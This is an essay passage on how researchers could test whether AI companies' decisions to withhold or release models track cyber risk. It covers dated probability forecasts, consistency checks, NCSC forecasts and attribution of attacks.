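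A company can give defenders early access and still heed the warning against delay if it limits both the length of the head start and its own use of the model during that time. For example, it could give outside defenders a new model before its own researchers use it to build the next one. It would lose some of its lead over competitors, which is probably why no company is known to do this.

### What would a real test need?

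To find out whether decisions track risk, researchers would need companies to record forecasts before each decision. A useful forecast would name a harm, a time period and a probability, for example a 5 per cent chance that the model contributes to an attack costing over $10 million within a year of release. It would give separate probabilities for general release, limited release and internal use only. Someone outside the company should keep a dated copy.

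Researchers could use these forecasts straight away to check whether a company was consistent. If it restricted a model with a forecast of 2 per cent and released one with a forecast of 10 per cent, it would have to point to a difference in benefits. Checking the forecasts' accuracy would take longer. Suppose companies forecast a 5 per cent chance of a serious incident for each of 40 releases, and none occurred. If the forecasts were right, the probability of that would be 0.95⁴⁰, or 13 per cent, so they could easily have been right. After 100 releases without an incident, the probability would be only 0.6 per cent, and the companies would almost certainly have been too pessimistic. Researchers would get an answer sooner if they also counted smaller incidents and near misses.

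In a public forecast in 2025, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would increase the number and impact of cyberattacks by 2027 by improving existing methods and adding few new ones. It also expected most groups to repurpose commercial and open-source models. Its account of autumn 2026 matches both predictions. But the NCSC both made the forecast and described the result, and the forecast concerned AI in general, so the match can't show whether any company should have withheld a particular model.

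A newer forecast shows why definitions matter. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects AI cyberattacks on British critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Unless someone specifies how much of an attack AI has to carry out, people could count almost any attack by then as confirming the forecast.

Investigators would also have to record which model an attacker used, how they got access, whether they had removed its safeguards and whether an older tool would have been enough. Victims usually can't find this out, and the developer of an open-weight model has no record of the attacker's use. Police and security agencies could sometimes recover this information from seized computers and resellers' accounts.

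For withheld models, researchers would have to rely on comparisons. They could compare models just above and just below a capability threshold, which companies treat differently even though their risks are probably similar. They could also track attacks after an open-weight model matches the capabilities of a withheld one. If attacks barely increased, the company may have been too cautious, or defenders may have used the delay to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited. Records of when organisations installed the relevant patches would help distinguish between these explanations.
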